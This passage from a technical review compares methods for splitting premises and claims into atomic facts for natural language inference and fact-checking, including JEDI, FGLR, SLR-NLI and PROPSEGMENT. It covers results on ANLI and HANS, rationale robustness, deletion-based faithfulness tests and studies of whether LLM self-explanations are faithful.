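The rewards contributed little to these scores. Before reinforcement learning, DecModel had only imitated examples, but it already scored 98.9 per cent for correctness and 93.7 per cent for completeness, the same completeness score as after reinforcement learning. DecModel's facts did not improve fact-checking either. The best verifier in Huang's test reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) of 74.7 per cent on whole claims, 73.3 per cent on GPT-4's facts and 72.4 per cent on DecModel's.

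*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* adds a reward for helping the verifier reach the right verdict. Its decomposer, Llama-3.1-8B, works through four steps for each sentence:

1. It finds the part that someone could check against evidence.
2. It rewrites that part so that it makes sense alone.
3. It notes relationships that the facts must preserve, such as cause or time.
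4. It writes the facts.

The model first learned from 13,700 examples by a version of Llama with 405 billion parameters. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the verifier gave each fact a probability of being true, and the geometric mean of these probabilities, p, became the probability for the whole sentence. If y is 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one, the reward is

1 − (p − y)²

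If a false sentence yields three facts with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, their geometric mean is 0.545 and the reward is 0.70. Leaving out the doubtful fact would raise the mean to 0.9 and lower the reward to 0.19, so training favors isolating the false part. Two further rewards cover the format and the quality of the facts. Another language model checks the quality against a list of problems that includes unsupported additions.

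The quality check proved necessary. A model trained without the initial examples, and rewarded only for format and the verifier's verdicts, wrote fewer facts. Training raised its macro-F1 from 67.5 to 72.7 on data like its training data, but lowered it from 68.6 to 64.9 on FELM, a set of ChatGPT answers on other subjects. The full method scored 73.2 and 67.2, respectively, so on FELM it still did slightly worse than the same model with only a prompt.

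The full method, which trains an 8-billion-parameter model, averaged a macro-F1 of 71.8 over six tests, slightly above the 71.1 of the 405-billion-parameter model, which was only prompted. With the same prompt, the untrained 8B model scored 69.2. With FActScore's older prompt, it scored 65.5, even though it wrote almost three times as many facts as the trained model.

*LLM-based Atomic Propositions Help Weak Extractors* (Pommeret, Gerald and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for when to stop splitting a sentence. Its decomposer, MPropositionneur-V2, has 600 million parameters and learned from Qwen3-32B in six languages. The model reprocesses its own output until a sentence comes back unchanged, which counts as proof that the sentence is atomic. After five rounds it drops any sentence that still changes, so the test can reduce coverage.

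They also explain why a decomposer may split "and" but not "or". They measure the information in a statement as −log₂ of the share of possible situations in which it is true. A cat and a dog can each be in the kitchen or not, which gives four situations:

| Statement | True in | Information |
|---|---|---|
| The cat and the dog are in the kitchen | 1 of 4 | 2 bits |
| The cat is in the kitchen | 2 of 4 | 1 bit |
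| The cat or the dog is in the kitchen | 3 of 4 | 0.42 bits |

A decomposer can safely derive "The cat is in the kitchen" from a sentence that joins it to another claim with "and", because the sentence already contains that information. If the sentence joins the claims with "or", deriving it would add information. Pommeret and colleagues have only partially checked, by hand, whether their model avoids such additions.

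Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, used a related decomposer, MPropositionneur-V2-large, on ANLI. It got stuck repeating itself on 7 per cent of the sentences. They removed duplicates and overlong propositions and kept at most 16 per sentence, but acknowledge that this cleaning can delete real facts. They then converted the propositions into triples such as "child AtLocation outdoors", and a classifier judged all the triples together without seeing the text. It scored 9 to 14 points lower on ANLI than the same model with the original text. Some of this drop came from the triples rather than the splitting, because the triples lose details such as the difference between "since 1953" and "in 1953".

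Another approach prompts a general model, then uses a program to check and repair its output. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) uses grammatical rules to find facts that still contain more than one statement, and also checks for missing names and numbers and for near-duplicates. In the paper's example, a model splits a sentence about Albert Einstein and writes "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", and the program replaces "He" with Einstein's name. The repairs removed between 47 and 100 per cent of the facts that contained more than one statement. On sentences from Wikipedia, repaired output from Qwen3-8B matched or exceeded unrepaired output from the commercial model Gemini Flash.

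Tran and colleagues let the language model correct its own list only once, because the model can create new compound facts while fixing old ones. The check for names and numbers confirms only that each one appears somewhere in the list, so it would pass a list that swapped the dates of Einstein's theory and his prize.

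## Extractive decomposition, which copies spans

An extractive decomposer has to decide where each fact starts and ends, but it does not have to word the facts. Finding these boundaries is difficult when a fact's words are scattered across a sentence.

### Cutting a hypothesis at noun phrases

SLR-NLI uses grammar to split the hypothesis, ending a span after each noun phrase. In the surfboard example, this gives "a man", "in a wetsuit", "walks out of the water" and "carrying a surfboard". An encoder then compares each span with the premise while the rest of the hypothesis is hidden. This takes one pass per span, but the verdict on a span cannot depend on other words in the hypothesis.

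Many of these spans are incomplete facts. "In a wetsuit" leaves out who is wearing it, so Stacey and colleagues also had the model judge longer spans that joined neighbouring ones, such as "a man in a wetsuit". The model then tended to rely on the longer spans, which show a reader less precisely what is wrong. Hiding all the longer spans in a tenth of the training examples raised the accuracy of the span labels from 84.8 to 87.9 per cent, measured against words that people had highlighted to explain the correct answers.

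SLR-NLI was 90.3 per cent accurate on SNLI, compared with 90.8 per cent for the same encoder applied to whole sentences. Three earlier systems that applied logical rules to SNLI scored between 81.2 and 87.8 per cent. The span labels also revealed a possible gender bias, as the model judged "a man" to be entailed when a premise mentioned a tattooed basketball player without giving a gender. Stacey and colleagues designed the method for hypotheses of about one sentence and did not expect it to work well on longer ones.

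### Facts whose words are not adjacent

"Alice and Bob went to the zoo" contains two facts. "Bob went to the zoo" is a continuous span, but "Alice went to the zoo" is not, because "and Bob" comes between "Alice" and "went". The same problem can arise whenever two facts share a subject or a verb.

PROPSEGMENT therefore defines a proposition as any set of words from a sentence. Chen and colleagues told their annotators to mark each distinct fact a reader learns directly from the sentence, and to include every relevant word, such as the name a pronoun refers to if that name is in the same sentence. A proposition could not simply combine other propositions. The marked words are usually not a grammatical sentence, but in informal trials people could easily turn them into one. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) still cites the corpus as the basis for training models to segment propositions.

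People often disagree about which words belong to a fact. Chen and colleagues counted two markings as the same proposition if their overlap was at least 80 per cent, where

overlap = number of words in both markings / number of words in either marking

They measured agreement with F1, which combines the shares of each person's propositions that the other also marked. Pairs of annotators averaged 57 per cent. Three of the researchers scored 67 per cent against the final version of the corpus, and the best model scored 56 per cent.

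That model was T5, a generative model that wrote out the sentence once for each proposition, with markers around the chosen words. An encoder, BERT, scored only 34 per cent. It had 20 separate output layers, one for each possible proposition, and each worked independently of the others. As a result, BERT repeated propositions in more than a fifth of the sentences, while T5 did so in less than 1 per cent.

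A method limited to continuous spans cannot mark the fact about Alice by itself. It can mark the whole sentence, which leaves the two facts together, mark only part of the fact, or omit it. SLR-NLI has this limit too. When Stacey and colleagues trained a version on people's highlighted explanations, they used only highlights that formed a single span.

Research on finding medical terms shows that allowing separate fragments creates other errors. The phrase "Severe joint pain in the shoulders and knees" describes two symptoms that share most of their words. *An Effective Transition-based Model for Discontinuous NER* (2020) describes a tagger that labelled eight of the nine words and punctuation marks correctly but assembled them into "Severe joint pain in the". *GapDNER* (2025) instead trains a model to mark the gaps as well as the fragments. In one example, the gap "and upper body" separates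 "severe joint" from "pain". A similar method might let a fact extractor keep Alice and skip Bob.

### How JEDI works

JEDI marks only continuous spans, which leaves far fewer candidates to search. A premise of 54 words, the average in its training data, has 1,485 continuous spans but about 18 quadrillion possible sets of words. JEDI can therefore score each candidate span separately, without an output layer for each fact.

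**1. Encoding.** The encoder processes the premise and the hypothesis together and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Popovič and Färber keep the vectors of the premise tokens, p₁ to pₙ, and of two special markers, one at the start of the input (vector c) and one at the end of the premise (vector d). They discard the vectors of the hypothesis tokens, but the hypothesis still affects the result because the encoder mixes information from both texts into every vector.

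**2. Global classification.** JEDI first judges the hypothesis against the whole premise. It cuts c and u = tanh(d) into k equal parts and calculates, for each label x,

P(x) = σ(Σₘ cᵐ · Wₓᵐuᵐ + bₓ)

The sum runs over the k parts, and training sets the weights Wₓᵐ and bₓ. Within each part, the formula multiplies every number from c by every number from u and weights the products. Cutting two vectors of 1,024 numbers each into 16 parts reduces the number of weights per label from about a million to 65,536.

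If the most likely label is neutral, JEDI returns neutral and stops.

**3. Span extraction.** Otherwise, JEDI estimates how likely each premise token is to start a fact:

P(start at i) = σ(w₁ · pᵢ + b₁)

It then pairs each likely start i with possible ends j and scores the pairs:

eᵢⱼ = W₂[pᵢ; pⱼ] + b₂

P(span from i to j) = σ(w₃ · eᵢⱼ + b₃)

Here [pᵢ; pⱼ] denotes the two vectors joined end to end. If six of the 54 words are likely starts, at most 324 pairs remain. One start can have several ends, so facts can be nested. In the Ottawa Sun premise, "The Ottawa Sun is a daily tabloid newspaper" is a fact inside the longer span that ends with "in Ottawa, Ontario, Canada".

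**4. Span classification.** JEDI calculates a second vector for each extracted span:

fᵢⱼ = W₄[pᵢ; pⱼ] + b₄

The classifier from step 2 then labels the span, with tanh(fᵢⱼ) in place of tanh(d).

**5. Final rule.** JEDI returns contradiction or entailment only if at least one span has the same label as the global classification. Otherwise it returns neutral.

For the hypothesis that Toronto Sun Publishing acquired the Ottawa Sun in the late nineties, the global label is contradiction, so JEDI continues to step 3. The table shows how the remaining steps might go. The three accepted spans come from Popovič and Färber's illustration, while the scores and the rejected span are hypothetical.

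| Candidate span | Span score | Contradiction score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Ottawa Sun is a daily tabloid newspaper | 0.94 | 0.03 | Neutral |
| it was acquired by (then) Toronto | 0.06 | not calculated | Rejected |
| it was acquired by (then) Toronto Sun Publishing Corporation in 1988 | 0.91 | 0.88 | Contradiction |
| April 2015, Sun Media papers were acquired by Postmedia | 0.83 | 0.12 | Neutral |

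One span contradicts the hypothesis and the global label is also contradiction, so the answer is contradiction, with the 1988 purchase as the evidence. If the global label had been entailment, the answer would have been neutral, because no span entails the hypothesis.

The global label therefore prevents a single misjudged span from causing a false contradiction. Accuracy on ANLI falls from 65.6 to 59.7 per cent without it. But when the global label is neutral, JEDI extracts no spans, so the reader gets a label without an explanation.

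The verdict on a span can also depend on words outside it. The vector for "it" can encode that "it" is the Ottawa Sun, so JEDI can judge the span correctly without replacing the pronoun, although the reader still sees only "it". *Sub-Sentence Encoder* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) relies on the same effect. Its encoder processes a whole sentence once, then averages the vectors of each fact's words, which don't have to be adjacent. The paper suggests that this may reduce the need for decontextualisation. Unlike JEDI, which finds its own spans, the encoder needs each fact's words to be marked in the input.

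JEDI's encoder processes the premise and hypothesis together, so its spans may also vary with the hypothesis. JEDI therefore cannot reuse its spans across hypotheses the way FGLR reuses its facts.

### The SYRP corpus

To train JEDI, Popovič and Färber needed premises annotated with both the spans that decide the answer and the spans of all the other facts. PROPSEGMENT would have been of limited use because only 0.2 per cent of its labels are contradictions, so they used language models to create the annotations.

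Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight generative model, marked the decisive spans. It received the premise, the hypothesis, the correct label and one worked example. Given the label, it only had to find the words that justified it, so it did not need to be especially good at NLI. One risk is that a model asked to justify a label may mark spans even when the label is wrong.

Popovič and Färber chose this model and its prompt after testing 15 models and 20 prompts on 100 examples they had marked by hand. Qwen's markings had an average overlap of 69 per cent with theirs, calculated with the same formula as in PROPSEGMENT. This figure may be slightly high, since they used the same examples to choose the model and prompt. But a low overlap does not always mean a bad marking. If one person marks "acquired by (then) Toronto Sun Publishing Corporation in 1988" and another marks only "in 1988", the overlap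 is 22 per cent, although both have found the contradiction.

The resulting corpus, SYRP (Synthetic Rationales for Premises), has about 1.5 million examples from eight datasets. Around 990,000 of them are entailments or contradictions and have marked spans. The table shows four of the datasets, with averages that exclude neutral examples.

| Dataset | Type of text | Words per premise | Spans per premise | Share of premise marked (%) |
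|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Image captions | 13 | 1.10 | 61.1 |
| ANLI | Wikipedia | 54 | 1.27 | 19.3 |
| ConTRoL | Exam passages | 439 | 1.53 | 14.5 |
| ContractNLI | Contracts | 1,643 | 1.42 | 7.6 |

The marked spans cover most of a short caption, so they save the reader little time, but in a contract they cover roughly 125 of more than 1,600 words. JEDI was trained only on ANLI, where most premises have one decisive span.

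Some answers depend on two separate passages. In the worked example for contradictions, the hypothesis is that Jesse James was a guerrilla in the Union army. One sentence of the premise describes the guerrillas' leader as "pro-Confederate", and the next places Jesse James "among the guerrillas". The example marks both phrases because neither contradicts the hypothesis alone. JEDI cannot join them into one atom, so it has to use context from the rest of the premise to label at least one of them a contradiction.

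### Mapping generated facts to spans

The second kind of marking came from the facts that GPT-3 had written for FGLR. Popovič and Färber turned these facts into spans in four steps:

1. They trained an encoder on the ANLI part of SYRP to label each premise token as supporting the hypothesis, contradicting it or neither.
2. They gave this encoder each generated fact as if it were a hypothesis.
3. They joined the tokens that supported the fact into a span.
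4. If the encoder found no span, they discarded the fact as a possible hallucination.

This works because a premise should entail any fact that a generator correctly drew from it, so the words that support the fact are probably its source. The mapping can also remove small details that the generator invented. In an example from an earlier draft, Popovič and Färber map the generated fact about "Sun Media Toronto" to the span "It is published by Sun Media", which leaves out the invented "Toronto".

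However, the encoder may also miss the source of a true fact, and that fact is then dropped from the training data. Popovič and Färber don't report how many facts they discarded. A fact that GPT-3 never listed can't receive a span either, so JEDI may learn to overlook the kinds of facts that GPT-3 tended to omit. JEDI needs no generative model once it is trained, but GPT-3 and Qwen largely determined what it learned to treat as a fact and as evidence.

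A simpler mapping compares the words directly. To train the sub-sentence encoder, Chen and colleagues reduced each word to its dictionary form, so that "acquires" matches "acquired", and then looked for the best overall match between the fact and the sentence. If a word occurred more than once, they favoured the occurrence near other matching words. This method can mark words that are not adjacent, but it would not match "bought" with "acquired", though JEDI's trained encoder might.

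Newer systems have the generator return the source words along with each fact. *FARCA* (2026) has GPT-4o return each fact with an exact span of the original sentence. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) has the model return a word-for-word quotation and uses a program to find its position, because language models often miscount positions. The quotation may not support the fact, so the system checks that separately. *MUCH* (2025) avoids the mapping problem by using a fixed algorithm to cut text at character positions. It reports that an earlier prompt-based method fails in about 5 per cent of cases.

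### Training on the spans

JEDI's training labels for each span depend on the label of the whole pair:

| Label of the pair | Decisive spans | Other fact spans |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Entailment | Neutral |
| Contradiction | Contradiction | Ignored |
| Neutral | None | Neutral |

A fact span that contains a decisive span also counts as decisive. These labels identify the decisive facts, which FGLR's training did not.

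In contradiction pairs, training masks the other facts (leaves them out of the loss) because some of them may agree with the hypothesis. For example, if the hypothesis is "The Ottawa Sun, a tabloid, first appeared in 1990", the span with the year 1983 contradicts it, but the span that calls the newspaper a tabloid supports part of it. A strict annotator would call the tabloid span neutral because it does not entail the whole hypothesis. Masking avoids having to choose a label for such spans.

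Neutral pairs have no decisive spans, so a model trained only on rationales can't learn spans from them. JEDI can still learn where facts start and end in these pairs, because the generated facts provide spans for every premise. Training therefore continues through all the steps even when the pair is neutral.

JEDI also needs examples of spans that are not facts. For each pair, Popovič and Färber sampled 50 random spans as negative examples, which made training faster. A random span may overlap a decisive span, and if at least 80 per cent of its tokens are inside the decisive span, it receives the same label. Taken literally, this rule would also label "by (then)" a contradiction in the Ottawa Sun example, although the phrase contains no date. Such mislabelled fragments may do little harm, since the extraction step should reject them before JEDI classifies them. The earlier draft's stricter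 rule required the random span to contain a whole decisive span that made up more than 80 per cent of its length.

Training combines four losses, for start tokens, spans, the global label and the span labels. Most facts are neutral towards a given hypothesis, so a model could score well on the span labels by always choosing neutral. For both the global and span labels, Popovič and Färber therefore used a loss designed for data in which one label is much more common than the others.

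### Limits of JEDI

JEDI splits only the premise. If a hypothesis has several sentences, the reader can see which part of the premise contradicts it, but not which sentence of the hypothesis is wrong. Popovič and Färber say their design could in theory be extended to split both texts, given suitable training data, because it comes from systems that classify relations between pairs of spans.

Later work has split both texts, but without copying spans. Feng and Bikakis (2026), in *Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, translate the premise and the hypothesis into logical formulas made of short atoms such as "dog runs" and "dog moves". A trained model links atoms across the two texts, for example by predicting that "dog runs" entails "dog moves", and a logic program then derives the label. The training data has labels only for whole sentence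 pairs, so training favours links that lead the program to the correct label. Accuracy was 11 to 27 points higher than when an ordinary NLI model, trained on whole sentences, chose the links. A version of JEDI that splits both texts would probably also need a verifier trained on short units. Boufouss and colleagues split both texts into generated propositions. Their system scored 89.7 per cent on SNLI, 1.9 points below the same model with the original text.

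Popovič and Färber also warn that the synthetic markings may contain errors that affect JEDI's explanations, especially on datasets or subjects unlike those they tested. They tested only English text from a few domains, not including medicine, and do not know how well the method would work in languages structured very differently from English.

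## Accuracy, robustness and whether the atoms decide the answer

JEDI copies its facts and FGLR generates them, so comparing the two gives some idea of how much accuracy each method loses. Popovič and Färber followed the set-up of Stacey and colleagues as closely as they could, and compared their results with the published scores for FGLR and SLR-NLI. All the systems were trained on ANLI and use DeBERTa-large, a larger version of the encoder used in most of the FGLR experiments. Each score is the average of ten training runs.

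Besides ANLI, the comparison covers three datasets that differ from the training data:

- ConTRoL has long passages from exams. The FGLR tests left out premises of 2,000 characters or more.
- RTE pairs a short passage with a statement. The only labels are entailment and no entailment.
- WNLI tests pronouns. The hypothesis replaces an ambiguous pronoun in the premise with one of the people or things it could refer to.

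The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| System | Atoms | ANLI | ConTRoL | RTE | WNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DeBERTa-large | none | 68.1 | 56.0 | 90.4 | 68.9 |
| JEDI with sentences | premise sentences | 67.9 | 57.6 | 90.6 | 67.8 |
| FGLR | generated facts | 67.7 | 52.7 | 82.0 | 77.0 |
| JEDI | premise spans | 65.6 | 54.3 | 87.7 | 73.7 |
| SLR-NLI | hypothesis spans | 64.1 | 54.7 | 87.5 | 65.8 |
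| Token highlighter | premise words | 65.8 | 46.3 | 88.8 | 65.3 |

The token highlighter is the same encoder that mapped generated facts to spans for JEDI's training. Here it applies the premise rule to the words it labelled.

No system that splits the text beats the plain model on ANLI, but splitting it into sentences brings the score within 0.2 points of that model's. Popovič and Färber call sentences a simpler and highly competitive choice when a reader does not need finer detail.

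FGLR beats JEDI by 2.1 points on ANLI, but the extra fact written using the hypothesis may account for the whole lead. That fact added 2.3 points with the smaller DeBERTa-base, although FGLR still scored higher than JEDI without it, at 58.4 against 57.0 per cent. Using the hypothesis this way is also fair, since JEDI's encoder processes it too when looking for spans.

The comparison between JEDI and SLR-NLI may also be flawed, because Stacey and colleagues trained the large version of SLR-NLI without 11 per cent of the examples for lack of memory. This probably doesn't explain JEDI's lead, which was even larger (4.0 points) with DeBERTa-base, where SLR-NLI missed almost no examples.

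### Where generated facts help and hurt

On the other datasets, the results depend heavily on how the generator changes the premise. On RTE, a standard NLI model scored 90.4 per cent with whole premises and 81.0 with generated facts. FGLR's special training raised this only to 82.0, so the generated facts seem to lose information needed for RTE. JEDI's lead of 5.7 points on RTE is therefore evidence in favour of copying. Its lead on ConTRoL is weaker evidence, since it shrinks from 1.6 points to 0.2 with DeBERTa-base.

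On WNLI the same standard model's accuracy rose instead, from 68.9 per cent with whole premises to 78.7 with generated facts. The generator may have made the task easier by resolving pronouns. For example, if the premise is "The statue did not fit in the crate because it was too tall" and the hypothesis is "The statue was too tall", a generator that writes self-contained facts has to replace "it". Once it has written "The statue was too tall", the verifier only has to match two identical sentences. FGLR's score on WNLI would then largely measure how well GPT-3.5-turbo, which wrote these facts, handles pronouns.

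The benefit of splitting also seems to depend on how strong the verifier is. The table shows accuracy on ANLI, in per cent, for three encoders that Stacey and colleagues tried, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Encoder | Whole premise | Sentences | Generated facts (FGLR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 48.1 | 49.2 | 50.1 |
| DeBERTa-base | 58.5 | 59.1 | 60.7 |
| DeBERTa-large | 68.1 | 67.5 | 67.7 |

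Splitting the premise into facts raises accuracy by about two points for the two weaker encoders and does not raise it for the strongest. Three encoders are too few to establish a trend, but if the pattern continues, the reason to split a premise for a modern model is to explain its decisions, not to improve its accuracy.

### HANS and the habit of matching words

A model can reach correct labels through heuristics that have little to do with meaning. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) describes three such heuristics and presents HANS, a dataset designed to expose them.

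| Habit | Premise | Hypothesis the habit wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any hypothesis made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor | The doctor paid the actor |
| Accept any continuous stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced | The actor danced |
| Accept any complete clause or phrase of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran | The artist slept |

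These habits usually give the right answer on ordinary training data. In MNLI, a widely used NLI dataset, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training examples in which the first habit gives the right answer and only 261 in which it fails. HANS has 30,000 examples, written from templates and labelled as entailment or non-entailment. The habits fail on half of them, so a model that always follows the habits scores 50 per cent. After training on MNLI, BERT almost always followed the habits. For example, it never gave the right label to pairs such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", where the first sentence does not entail the second.

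Popovič and Färber ran their own systems on HANS, together with versions of JEDI that lack one component. All scores are percentages.

| System | ANLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| JEDI with sentences | 67.9 | 83.1 |
| JEDI, global classification only | 68.2 | 80.1 |
| Plain DeBERTa-large | 68.1 | 79.1 |
| JEDI | 65.6 | 76.9 |
| JEDI with an ordinary loss | 65.3 | 74.5 |
| JEDI without the global check | 59.7 | 73.3 |
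| Token highlighter | 65.8 | 33.0 |

JEDI and the token highlighter are almost equally accurate on ANLI, but JEDI scores 44 points higher on HANS. Popovič and Färber conclude that judging whole facts makes a model rely less on shallow heuristics. JEDI still scores 73.3 per cent without the global check, so the check is not the main cause of the gap.

However, word matching alone cannot explain the token highlighter's low score. To score 33.0 per cent, the highlighter must have rejected at least a third of the true entailments, which word matching would have classified correctly. The premise rule may be part of the cause, since it rejects an entailment if even one word is wrongly labelled a contradiction.

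The plain DeBERTa-large model, which doesn't split anything, scores 2.2 points higher than JEDI, so JEDI mostly avoids a weakness of token highlighting and does not make the encoder more robust. The 83.1 per cent for sentences isn't evidence that splitting helps either, because each HANS premise is one sentence. The only atom is therefore the whole premise, and this version of JEDI classifies it twice and requires both results to agree. The HANS scores also come from one trained model per system, not ten, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance.

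HANS is a hard test for copied spans because the false hypothesis is often a span of the premise. If JEDI extracts "the artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran", the span matches the hypothesis word for word, and only the surrounding context can prevent a false prediction of entailment.

Popovič and Färber give no HANS score for FGLR, so their experiment can't show whether copying or rewriting is more robust. Rewriting could be more robust because a good generator would not list "The artist slept" as a known fact, which would leave the verifier with nothing to accept. But if the generator did list it, the verifier could not catch the mistake, because it never receives the premise. The result does support their hypothesis that a system can avoid the token highlighter's collapse without generating text.

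### Training on rationales

Popovič and Färber see the token highlighter's failure as part of a known problem with training on rationales, but the evidence they cite is more mixed. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested models that select a rationale and then answer from it alone. They added a misleading sentence to each input. For the claim that Jennifer Lopez was married, they added "Jason Bourne was unmarried".

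The table shows how many points each model lost on FEVER and on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset.

| Model | FEVER | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 12.8 | 28.1 |
| Rationale model | 5.2 | 20.6 |
| Rationale model trained on marked rationales | 8.8 | 30.0 |

Selecting a rationale helped on four of the five datasets. It did not help on hotel reviews, where the rationale models selected words like "dirty" and "clean" even when the added sentence was about a car. Training on marked rationales removed some of the benefit on FEVER and all of it on SQuAD. On FEVER, the model included the misleading sentence in its rationale 88 per cent of the time with that training and 56 per cent of the time without that training.

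Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by inserting random Wikipedia sentences into the training passages and teaching the model not to select them. On FEVER, the loss fell from 8.8 to 3.9 points. JEDI's training may help for a similar reason, since it includes many facts irrelevant to the hypothesis. But HANS contains no added sentences, so the two experiments test different weaknesses.

An attack can also change the rationale a model selects without changing its prediction. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) describes attacks that did this even to models trained on human rationales. Accuracy under attack is therefore a poor measure of how stable the highlighted evidence is.

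### How much the atoms decide

In FGLR, the verdicts on the atoms fully determine the answer, and the verifier judges each atom without the rest of the premise. Stacey and colleagues' definition of atomic inference excludes methods that use other parts of the input to judge an atom, so JEDI does not qualify.

Isolation doesn't guarantee that the decisive fact is a good reason. One ANLI premise describes the Aberdeen Fortress Royal Engineers, a British Army unit that served on the Western Front in the First World War, became an air defence unit in the 1930s and served in that role in the Second World War. The hypothesis is that it served in air defence in the First World War. FGLR labelled one fact a contradiction, namely that the unit became an air defence unit and served as one in the Second World War. The generator had left out the date of the change, so the fact doesn't rule out air defence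 service in the First World War, and the verifier reached the right label from insufficient evidence. The explanation is faithful to the model because this fact produced the answer, and a careful reader can see the gap in the evidence.

The reader can't see why the generator chose its facts. This matters most for the fact it writes when given the hypothesis, because a capable generator could in effect decide the answer itself and write a sentence that leads the verifier to it. The verifier's label would then be easy to trace, but the generator would have made the real decision without explaining it.

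JEDI's spans have much less influence on the answer. Because the global classification has to agree with them, they can change an entailment or a contradiction to neutral, but they can never change one into the other. The global classification chooses between entailment and contradiction using the whole text, and it gives no explanation. It is also the more accurate part, scoring 68.2 per cent on ANLI when used alone. Requiring agreement with the spans lowers the score to 65.6 per cent.

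When only the spans determine the answer, JEDI scores 59.7 per cent, 8 points below FGLR (67.7 per cent), which has no global check. This gap is more relevant than the 2.1 points between the full systems for a reader who wants the atoms to determine the answer.

The span verdicts are not independent of the global one either. Each span's vector carries context from both texts, and the span classifier combines it with c, the vector used for the global classification. If c encodes "contradiction", the classifier could give a span that label regardless of the span's content. Training discourages this in entailment pairs, where facts that don't decide the answer must be labelled neutral, but not in contradiction pairs, where training ignores those facts. How often the global label affects span verdicts in this way is unknown.

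JEDI gives no evidence for neutral verdicts, and about 43 per cent of the ANLI pairs in the SYRP corpus are neutral. For these pairs, FGLR would list every fact and label each one neutral. A program could make JEDI continue after a neutral verdict and print its spans, but those spans would have played no part in the answer.

### Deleting the evidence

ERASER's two deletion tests, comprehensiveness (removing the rationale) and sufficiency (keeping only the rationale), could show how much JEDI depends on the spans it displays. For methods that give every word a score instead of marking a fixed rationale, DeYoung and colleagues average over rationales of increasing length:

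Comprehensiveness = ⅙ Σₖ [s(x) − s(x without Rₖ)]

Sufficiency = ⅙ Σₖ [s(x) − s(Rₖ alone)]

As before, s is the probability of the predicted label. The sum runs from k = 0 to 5. R₀ is empty, and R₁ to R₅ contain the highest-scoring 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words.

DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways of scoring words for a BERT-based model on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human rationales. A good scoring method has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

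| Source of the word scores | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Gradients | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| Attention weights | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Random | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME changes the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. Gradients measure how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in each word's vector. Attention weights did worse than random scores on sufficiency, even though they matched the words people had marked better than random scores did.

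Neither Popovič and Färber nor Stacey and colleagues report these measures for their systems, but FGLR's premise rule partly determines the results. If one fact triggers a contradiction, that fact alone gives the same answer, so it is always sufficient. Deleting every fact labelled a contradiction always changes the answer, but deleting just one may not. In the Ottawa Sun example, FGLR labelled two nearly identical facts about the 1988 purchase as contradictions, so deleting either one alone would not change the answer.

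These guarantees apply only to the list of facts. To test the whole system, a researcher would have to delete the purchase from the premise and run the generator again. If the generator still produced the fact, perhaps from memory, the premise was not the source of the fact.

DeYoung and colleagues treat rationale models as faithful by construction if the part that answers receives only the selected text. JEDI has no such guarantee because its classifier uses vectors that encode the whole input, so the tests would be more informative for JEDI. A simple check would be to run it on "it was acquired by (then) Toronto Sun Publishing Corporation in 1988" as the entire premise. If the label changed, the original verdict must have depended on other words.

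Even then, a change in the output may only show that the input was strange, because deleting or masking words can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data (*Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, 2025). This would affect JEDI more than FGLR's verifier, which learned from short, separate facts. The scores can also be manipulated. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly improved a model's scores on both measures without changing its predictions or explanations on normal test inputs. Their method exploits the difference between complete inputs and the fragments that the tests create.

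### Explanations by large language models

A general language model can also explain its own answer by pointing to words in the input or writing free text. No rule connects such an explanation to the answer, so researchers have to test whether the two are connected.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked two models to name the single most important word in the input, then replaced that word with a placeholder and checked whether the answer changed. On SNLI, it changed in 20 per cent of cases for the smaller model and 18 per cent for the larger. After training on words that deletion had shown to be influential, the figures rose to 46 and 30 per cent. The scores are low partly because the test is strict, as many answers don't depend on any single word. In a sentiment task, even the most influential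 word changed the answer only about a third of the time. The models are versions of Tulu 2, which is several generations old.

Newer and larger models may do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested explanations in which a model edits the input to try to change its own answer. With each doubling in model size, the edits changed the answer 12 percentage points more often.

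A correct quotation or citation doesn't prove that the model used the source. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) give the example of a medical system that recalls an answer from its training and then cites a document that happens to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this "post-rationalization". Van Dort and Heuss traced how Llama-3.1-8B decides whether to add a citation to a short factual answer. The decision relied heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question, and the model's representation of the answer was not among the main drivers. They studied only one small model, but the finding is relevant to any system that asks a generator to copy out its evidence.

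The most encouraging results for free text come from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. Their 18 models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answers. Five other models then predicted its answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

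Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

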